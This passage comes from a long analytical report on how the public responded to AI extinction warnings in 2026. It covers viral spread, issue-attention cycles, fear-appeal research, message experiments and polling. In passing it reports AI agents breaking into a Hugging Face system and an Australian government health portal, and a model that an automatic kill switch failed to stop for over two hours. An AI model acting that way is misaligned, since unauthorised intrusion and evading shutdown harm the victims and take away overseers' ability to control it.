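The firm doesn't seem to have a single agenda, since it has represented both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Salon quotes Gebru as saying the "machine-god narrative" exists to distract people from weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to fire workers.

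Organised campaigns about AI risk do exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to spread warnings. Suspicions of a hidden network predate that report. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that the funder Open Philanthropy had paid for a worldwide campaign about "Godlike" AI. A spokesperson for the funder told Fortune (2025) that it supported nonpartisan work on managing risks and also believed in AI's enormous potential. Its founders are Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. That is a real financial link, but a shared funder doesn't show that anyone planned this thread.

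Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist who covers the AI industry, argues that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, AI companies would have bought themselves a better reputation. This is a good reason to doubt that money alone can buy that much attention, but it may be easier to spread a message that an audience already suspects is true than one it doesn't want to hear.

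The spread formula gives a more exact reason to doubt that friends' early shares explain the thread's reach. Starting with ten friends instead of one sharer multiplies the expected number of sharers by ten, whatever R is. With R at 0.8, that means 50 sharers instead of five. Reaching 164,000 reposts requires an R very close to 1 or above it, which friends can't supply. They may have supplied the early burst of activity that X's algorithm responds to, so the planning could have determined whether the thread took off, but how far it spread after that depended on strangers.

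Proof of staging would cast doubt on Coxon's honesty, and so on the parts of the thread that readers can't verify, but his colleagues' public support doesn't depend on who booked his interviews.

### After September

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem typically rises and falls. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with optimism that society can solve the problem if it tries. Next, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines because some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and a new problem draws attention away. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created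 during the alarm continue to work on it.

September fits the first half of this sequence quite well. Insiders had worried for years before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's thread brought the alarm. Company heads rushed to endorse a plan for pacing development, which showed some of the confidence Downs described. The argument about costs began almost immediately. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said he was deeply suspicious of companies that wanted an exemption from that law while lobbying for new rules.

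It is much less clear whether interest then declined. A proper test would need weekly counts of news articles and Google searches for October and November, and no such counts seem to be public. Google Trends could also mislead, because it shows searches relative to their highest point in the chosen period. After a peak like September's, even fairly high interest in November would look like a collapse.

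Views on Coxon's thread are a weak substitute for a direct measure of how long people kept thinking about extinction. Nearly nine tenths of the final 171 million had accumulated by 10 September, two days after he posted. But X's algorithm quickly stops showing old posts, so the figures reflect the platform more than people's attention to the subject.

The podcast *Machine Gods*, which NPR makes with the journalists Kevin Roose (the columnist who interviewed Sydney) and Casey Newton, started on 21 October with an episode on rogue AI agents. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) counted 11 episodes up to 20 November. Five of them, all between 4 and 18 November, dealt with the scandal around Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned later that month. The podcast's attention seems to have shifted from dangerous software to a powerful man's downfall,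 which is a better story by the usual news values. This is weak evidence, because it covers a single podcast, the count comes from a partisan article that aimed to discredit the show, and the programme didn't exist in September, so its later coverage can't be compared with that month's.

Downs would have had reasons to expect a slow decline. He thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. AI fits the second condition, since millions of people use it and a few companies earn a great deal from it. It doesn't fit the others, because extinction would affect everyone and rogue machines are exciting. Downs made a similar exception for pollution, which he expected to hold the public's interest longer than most problems because it threatened almost everyone and had obvious villains.

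New incidents can also restart the cycle. In the second half of September, according to Fladgate, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal, and an automatic kill switch failed to stop another model for more than two hours. Each break-in gives reporters something new to write about, while an abstract warning stays in the news only if people keep repeating it.

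Grants may also keep the subject in the news. On 5 October the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose main funder is Moskovitz's philanthropy, announced $10 million in grants for newsrooms. NPR received the first two, $250,000 for a reporting team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*. Newsrooms with such grants have a reason to keep covering AI after their audience loses interest, much like the agencies in the last stage of Downs's cycle.

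## What extinction warnings and shock do to audiences

Jacob Coxon said he had wanted his resignation thread to go only "a bit viral". Other campaigners have set out to shock people, because they think a blunt statement that AI could kill everyone will make the public and politicians take the danger seriously. Their critics expect audiences to laugh, despair or look away. Psychologists have argued about using fear to persuade people since the 1950s, and researchers have recently tested several kinds of alarming message about AI.

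### Provocation as a strategy

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers from technology. Over 1,100 technology experts signed the letter, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*, and the total number of signatories later passed 30,000.

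A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in *TIME* why he had not signed. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that if somebody built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing an illegal data centre. The next day a Fox News reporter's question about the article drew laughter at a White House briefing.

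The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 was much milder. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability and made no specific demand. The Center said that people found it hard to voice such fears, and that the signatures would show how many experts shared them. In effect, it was trying to start the kind of preference cascade that Zvi Mowshowitz saw in September 2026.

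In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they insist in the introduction that the title is not hyperbole. That month the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. The San Francisco Standard (2025) quotes his call for people to "act as if this emergency is real". Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later.

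Soares defends bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches them to find the fear shameful, while one who treats extinction as an obvious threat is more likely to get a serious response. Some readers doubted that timid delivery was a big part of the problem.

Soares also rejects the popular fallback argument that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny. He thinks this argument does damage because few people who have studied the question consider the danger tiny. *Big bang, low bar* defends a related principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. That principle can be a sound rule for governments even if it is a poor way for campaigners to open their case.

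There are several arguments against blunt extinction warnings. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Trippenbach and colleagues think that a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gets attention but then makes most people defensive, so they dismiss it. Warnings that give a date also make their authors less credible if the date passes without the predicted disaster.

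Experiments can test Soares's claim that bluntness works better, but nobody seems to have compared a confident extinction speech with an embarrassed one. Such a test wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because if Soares believes that everyone will die, honesty gives him a reason to say so even if a softer message would win more support.

### Fear and the ability to act

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. A week later, the net share who had adopted the recommended habits was 36 per cent after the mildest lecture and 8 per cent after the most frightening one, which showed badly diseased gums. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues urged Yale students to get a tetanus injection. Among students who also got a campus map and help planning when to go, 28 per cent went, compared with 3 per cent of those who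 got only the warning. More frightening pictures made students more likely to say they would go, but not more likely to go.

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Kim Witte built such findings into the most widely used theory of fear appeals. According to Witte, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

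People who feel capable of acting against a danger try to control it, for example by getting an injection. People who don't feel capable try to control their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, deciding that the speaker is exaggerating, or making jokes. More fear therefore leads to more action only while people still feel capable of acting. Beyond that point, it makes them defend themselves against the message.

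Evidence for the second half of the theory is mixed. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found that fear appeals worked on average and worked better when they told people what to do, and they found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reviewed the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense of being able to act, and found that frightening people changed behaviour only when that sense was strong. Both results suggest adding an action to a warning, but they disagree about whether a warning works without one.

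A fear appeal suits cloned-voice fraud, because a family can agree on a password in a minute and the password probably works, but it is poorly suited to extinction. If Anna, the invented nurse, accepts that AI may kill her children, she can write to her representative, but her letter matters only if thousands of others write too and companies in other countries also comply. Coxon's warning presented a high threat but, as *Fortune*'s Forlini complained, did not say what people should do.

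The theory also predicts that the same warning will affect audiences differently. The hunger strikers were addressing executives, who can slow their own companies, so the chief executive of an AI company has much less reason than Anna to feel helpless.

### Do extinction warnings distract from immediate harms?

According to the distraction claim, talk of extinction makes people care less about the damage AI already does. This resembles the psychological idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which a new fear displaces old ones. Hoes and Gilardi designed their three headline experiments to test the distraction claim, and the results above on existential ratings show only that readers took in the headlines.

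They ran the first study on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. After the headlines, participants rated how capable AI was of causing immediate harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading none. A negative number would support the distraction claim.

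| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | P, corrected for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of them is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, just missed significance and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample.

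The third study found no significant effect on impact. Its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely in that study. But the second and third studies' estimates for impact are 0.53 points apart, which is more than chance would easily produce. The second study's sample was half British and each person rated only one harm, and either difference might explain the gap.

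Participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. None of the three questions measured worry, though the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents the results as greater worry about present problems. In the release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which describes the evidence more accurately than the headline.

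Distraction could also occur within institutions, which surveys of individuals don't measure. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a regulator with 20 staff must choose how to divide them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this distinction and says that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. Testing that would require comparing budgets, hiring records and meeting agendas from before and after a wave of alarm.

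### Good news, bad news and one sentence about the end of humanity

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines. Other researchers tested whole articles in May 2024, in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Their sample was 3,165 Americans, matched to the census. One group read a 426-word mock news story, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about better diagnoses, personalised teaching and safer streets. Another read a 405-word story on the same subjects that emphasised errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write. The control group read only a short definition of AI. All the answers used seven-point scales, and the table shows differences from the control group.

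| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Trust that science solves problems | No significant change | −0.22 |
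| Belief that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The second and third rows may contain a copying error, because the published text gives the same figures for two different questions. Bad news changed opinions two to three times as much as good news, and it also lowered trust in science. It raised support for regulation by only 0.21 points, far less than it lowered support for AI, so people can turn against a technology without concluding that the government should regulate it.

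Two features of the design may have inflated the effects. Each article contained several claims, so nobody can tell which ones caused the effects. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not affect the control group. The final analysis had 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out about equal in size, many inattentive readers were removed from the article groups, leaving people who were easier to influence.

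The closest test of a short extinction message is an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in which one group read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". In that group, 55 per cent supported AI development, compared with 58 per cent of people who read no such sentence and 59 per cent of people who read a positive one. This small difference fits the view that an unsupported warning of extinction persuades few people, although a statement signed by famous scientists might do more.

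### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person read one short story about facial-recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed by AI. Half the stories followed a single victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, which the researchers edited for consistency.

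Every kind of story raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it slightly more than stories about mass harm, by 0.06 points (P = 0.016). Participants found the single-victim stories more vivid, and in a mediation analysis vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The researchers also considered whether one person's misfortune might feel more controllable than a mass harm, but perceived control explained almost none of the difference. The mediation analysis is suggestive at best because the researchers randomised the type of victim, not the vividness, and stories that people found vivid may have differed in other ways.

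This result on perceived control doesn't contradict Witte's theory, because the study measured concern and never asked participants to do anything. In Witte's theory, people who feel helpless can be extremely concerned, and their helplessness affects what they do next.

The most compelling story, about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that had not come from a news report. An imagined future victim can therefore be as gripping as a real one, which should encourage campaigners who want to make extinction concrete but concern people who think such stories should be true.

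Making people feel pity doesn't necessarily make them support a law. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) report that single victims usually attract more emotion and larger donations, but that studies of policy support have found the opposite. In their own experiments on charitable appeals, they found no difference between one victim and many. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar offered a likely explanation for the policy findings in the 1990s. News stories about individual cases lead viewers to blame the individuals involved, while stories about general conditions lead them to blame society and government. Campaigners for licensing large AI models may therefore need individual stories to attract attention and statistics to build support for a law.

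### Robots on the factory floor

For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people, representative of German workers in age and gender, a mock newspaper report of a few sentences about robots that work beside people. Half the reports were positive and half negative, and each covered jobs, autonomy or safety. The positive safety report said that severe injuries could fall by 30 per cent, and the negative one said that they could rise by 30 per cent.

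Readers' ratings of the positive and negative articles lay 59 per cent apart on a scale from reassuring to frightening, but their views of the robots differed much less. On scales from 0 to 100, people who read a positive article rated the robots' safety at 61.4 on average, against 55.8 among those who read a negative one. They rated the benefits at 64.8 against 62.8, and overall value at 60.0 against 56.8. These gaps are about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

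Brauner and colleagues also report that negative articles changed how people weighed risks against benefits. They conclude that risk became a "dealbreaker", meaning that benefits counted for little once people felt unsafe. The published figures suggest the reverse. The questions on the risk scale asked how safe people felt, and the researchers seem to have flipped the sign of the scale's main effect but not of its interaction with benefits. If the scale is read as measuring safety, their equation for the negative group predicts an average value of 57.4, close to the observed 56.8. With the signs as printed, it predicts a negative value, which is impossible.

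In the corrected reading, raising perceived benefits from the lowest to the highest possible score adds 63 points to a robot's value for someone who feels completely unsafe, but only 31 points for someone who feels completely safe. After bad news, benefits therefore mattered most to the people who felt least safe. This makes sense, because someone who thinks a robot is dangerous needs a good reason to work beside it. Applied loosely to AI, the result suggests that people who have seen alarming news may still be swayed by arguments about medical cures. But the study was about factory robots, and its authors would have to confirm the correction.

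### An audience that came to hear about extinction

None of the experiments so far presented an audience with a full argument for AI extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

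Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of respondents did not change their answer. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, because the survey offered only seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one range. The change was concentrated among newcomers.

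| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Confidence also rose, most among people with little prior familiarity. The decline among experts comes from two people out of ten, so it means very little.

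The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from that of sitting for an hour in a room with worried people and then answering the same questions again. The speaker was also one of the paper's authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second, a group that would include anyone who left in disgust. Even so, newcomers in this willing audience moved towards the speaker's view, which counts against the idea that people always recoil from blunt talk of extinction.

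### The case for concrete messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians respond to issues the public ranks as important, that AI ranks low, and that talk of extinction can't raise its ranking. The argument depends on several claims about psychology and public behaviour, some stronger than others.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about death put people off. They rely on terror management theory, which says that people reminded of death protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs, and they acknowledge that they are inferring its relevance to AI from other subjects. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a coordinated attempt by 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also hard to reconcile with their argument, because it showed so much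 death and yet they cite it as a successful campaign. They reply that viewers in 1983 remembered the Second World War, which explains why the film seemed realistic but not why the deaths didn't put viewers off.

**People underestimate exponential growth.** There is good evidence for this bias, which may explain why forecasts of rapid AI progress feel like fiction. But the same bias should make rapid job losses hard to imagine, and jobs are the theme Trippenbach and colleagues recommend most. Viewers also don't need to understand exponential growth to be frightened by a break-in that has already happened.

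The claim that abstract dangers don't stick has the best support. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that a warning about the particular risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered people's trust in them more than a general warning did, even though every group saw example conversations about health. The vividness study weakly supports the claim too. However, the nerve-agent story shows that a danger can feel concrete before it has happened. Making a danger feel close may also not be enough to change support for policy. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' co-writing experiment on science funding, the risk came to feel much nearer, but support for policy hardly changed.

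**Years of extinction warnings seem to have mobilised few people.** Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025, apart from modest peaks such as the one after the extinction statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after reports that teenagers had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, and in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. People who worry about extinction may search for something else, however, such as the title of a book. Polls throughout the period found about 60 per cent of people concerned about losing control of AI, so the warnings had at least not reduced concern.

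Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their own test on 20 and 21 October 2025. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, drawn at random from 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of six themes overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but according to the body, it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

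Because this method forces people to choose, it measures how messages rank against each other, not how persuasive each one is. Suppose the jobs message would make 12 per cent of people sign a petition and the extinction message 11 per cent. The extinction message would come last every time, but a campaign that used it would get almost as many signatures. If it persuaded people who don't care about jobs, the campaign would do better to use both. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received one lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues recalculated the average without it.

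Participants were also predicting their own behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did in two experiments with 14,779 participants. Conversations with an AI system raised signatures on real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour. The message people prefer in a test may therefore not be the one that gets the most signatures on a real petition. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, too, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

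The last step in the argument is that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also limit catastrophic ones. Safety tests, outside audits and whistleblower protections could limit both kinds of harm. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns could also end in small measures such as age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control. Campaigns about present harms may therefore win public support without reducing the risk of extinction.

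### Does September 2026 count against this?

Coxon's thread drew 171 million views, a clear counterexample to the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that existential warnings "struggle to capture attention". The thread also counts against their suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, unless nearly all those viewers scrolled past it.

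Other parts of their argument still hold up fairly well after September. The Hugging Face break-in had given people a recent example of an abstract danger, with a named victim. Trippenbach and colleagues had also argued in 2025 that the public sees AI as part of a larger set of grievances, which fits Lichtenberg's explanation that hostility to data centres had prepared the audience for Coxon. On this reading, extinction warnings spread once concrete events have prepared people for them, which would explain both the quiet years before 2026 and the alarm that followed.

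Attention also differs from mobilisation. The events of September would refute the main claim if people had joined campaigns, written to their representatives or started naming AI unprompted among the most important problems, and were still doing so months later. View counts don't measure any of this. Much of the visible response came from company heads and politicians. Under Witte's theory, they should act more readily than the public because they have something they can do.

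### One reading, answered at once

The other randomised experiments on messages about AI have the same limits as Hoes and Gilardi's headline studies. Participants saw the message once, answered immediately and were mostly paid online volunteers. None of the papers reports asking the same people again a week later. Paid participants also give a text more attention than most people give the news, and some may guess what the researchers hope to find. The Harvard audience was unpaid and heard the argument in person, but it was self-selected.

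Warnings and shocks matter less if their effects fade quickly. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and where television advertisements ran in a Texas election campaign. The advertisements strongly raised support for the candidate, but most of the gain vanished within about a week. If the effects of AI warnings fade as fast, a one-off shock such as a hunger strike would have little lasting effect.

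Real audiences, however, see warnings repeatedly. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, reading headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points. If each week's headlines had that effect, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect lasted until the following week, the total would approach 0.28/(1 − r). If a tenth lasted, the total would level off at 0.31 points, barely more than after one reading. If half lasted, it would reach 0.56. If nine tenths lasted, the formula gives 2.8, more than half the length of a five-point scale, although people would reach the top of the scale or stop reacting long before that. The published experiments are consistent with all three cases because none measured r.

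Outside experiments, people also hear replies to warnings. A moderator raised objections at the Harvard event, but nobody answered the alarming message in the randomised experiments. In experiments on other political issues, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tend to cancel each other out. People who followed the news in September 2026 would have seen Coxon's warning next to a Pentagon official's remark about a "doom loop", often on the same screen.

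## What surveys show about public fear of AI

Surveys of the wider public are needed to measure how many people fear AI and whether that number is growing, because randomised experiments measure only how a message affects the people who read it. Since 2023, pollsters have found alarm about AI in anywhere from 4 to more than 70 per cent of Americans, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions they asked.

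### How the question shapes the answer

In early April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. YouGov had just asked them whether AI would overtake human intelligence and quoted the Future of Life Institute's open letter on "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have made them more pessimistic.

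After criticism online and in the press, YouGov ran the survey again with 1,000 citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about the letter later. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10 per cent did. Again, 46 per cent were concerned (18 per cent very, 28 per cent somewhat), so the surrounding questions had made almost no difference.

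The answers about the other eight causes help to interpret that number. Two thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about a world war. Pandemics (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent) also ranked ahead of AI. Alien invasion ranked last, but 25 per cent were still at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity. Some people evidently express concern about any catastrophe a pollster names. Only 43 per cent had said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general, although anyone concerned about extinction from AI or nuclear weapons should logically be concerned about extinction in general.

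Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans later that month and found much less alarm with different questions. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 42 per cent of respondents chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI, which ranked below pandemics, climate change and asteroids. When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72 per cent answered a little or not at all.

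Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" can express belief, dread of the outcome or everyday anxiety. Anna, the invented nurse, would truthfully tell YouGov that she was very concerned and Rethink Priorities that she hardly worried from day to day.

Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. YouGov's poll set no time limit, and 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 22 per cent thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within the next ten.

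The answers a survey offers can affect its results even more than the question does. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41 per cent more harm than good, and 46 per cent equal amounts. Three months later Rethink Priorities found that 48 per cent expected more good, 31 per cent more harm, and 19 per cent an even balance. Its survey offered more gradations of good and harm, and it didn't describe AI as "computers that can think for themselves", as Monmouth's had. These differences probably explain the gap, since opinion is unlikely to have changed so much in three months.

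The same problem affects the polls of 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent say that AI does more harm than good, compared with 55 per cent in a Quinnipiac University poll in March. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent do, but Quinnipiac's figures include no such group. Gallup also asks about society, while Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives.

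Wording doesn't always matter this much, or some polls may be too small to detect its effect. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development: one with no arguments, one that cited the technology leaders' fears and one that added their critics' reply. Support was 57, 61 and 60 per cent, and YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 7 points. In YouGov's larger poll some days earlier, 69 per cent had supported a pause when the question cited the leaders' fears.

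### Why 46 per cent and 73 per cent are not a trend

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 27 points higher than YouGov's 46 per cent from 2023, but the difference may not mean that concern rose by that much, or that three years of warnings caused the rise.

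But YouGov asked about AI *causing* the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac about systems that *could potentially threaten* survival. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone could still tell Quinnipiac they are concerned. YouGov also surveys people who have signed up to answer questions online, while Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers and talk to whoever agrees. Some people may be more willing to admit a worry about aliens online than to a stranger on the phone.

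Another 2023 poll shows how much wording alone might affect the results. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), published about five weeks after YouGov's repeat, reported an Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent believed AI could threaten civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had made headlines in the meantime, but one resignation probably didn't move opinion by 15 points. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that by August 2025, two thirds of Americans thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Softly worded questions about danger were therefore getting agreement from 60 to 70 per cent of Americans well before the alarm of September 2026. Fear of extinction may really have grown since 2023, but measuring the change would require asking a similar sample the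 old question again.

Careless comparison of polls can also make fear seem to fall. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent held that view in a May 2026 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Comparing the two figures directly would suggest that Americans became less worried over a period that included the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation thread.

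A third kind of false trend appears when a survey asks a question for the first time. Chapman University in California ranks Americans' fears every year, and the Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("AI enters the 10 biggest fears for the first time"), from Gazzetta.gr, gives the 2026 ranking. AI harming the political process came third, with 51.9 per cent afraid or very afraid, and AI harming the economy came seventh, with 49.7 per cent. But 2026 was the first year Chapman asked specifically about these fears, so nobody knows where they would have ranked in 2025.

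### American polls since May 2026

The most quoted number of September was 63 per cent, from a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico in the week after Coxon's thread. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the figure in its headline. It combines three answers. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Counting only the two stronger answers would have given a headline figure of 37 per cent. The subheading of the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds warned of moderate risk, but that is roughly the share for all three answers together.

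The 17 per cent figure is hard to take literally, since it would mean that about 45 million American adults think the destruction of humanity is almost certain. Many of these respondents may have chosen the strongest answer to express strong disapproval of AI.

Most polls show that Americans want AI development to slow down, but support for a halt depends on what kind of halt pollsters describe. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Very few people wanted to stop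 AI completely in a poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), so a temporary stop for safety tests is evidently much more popular than a permanent one. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The next table includes one poll taken before the alarm and one taken after it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey that the magazine *The Argument* ran months before Coxon's thread. *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (WSHU, 2026) covers a survey that Sacred Heart University in Connecticut ran after the November elections.

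| Poll | When, in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | Likely: 27% |
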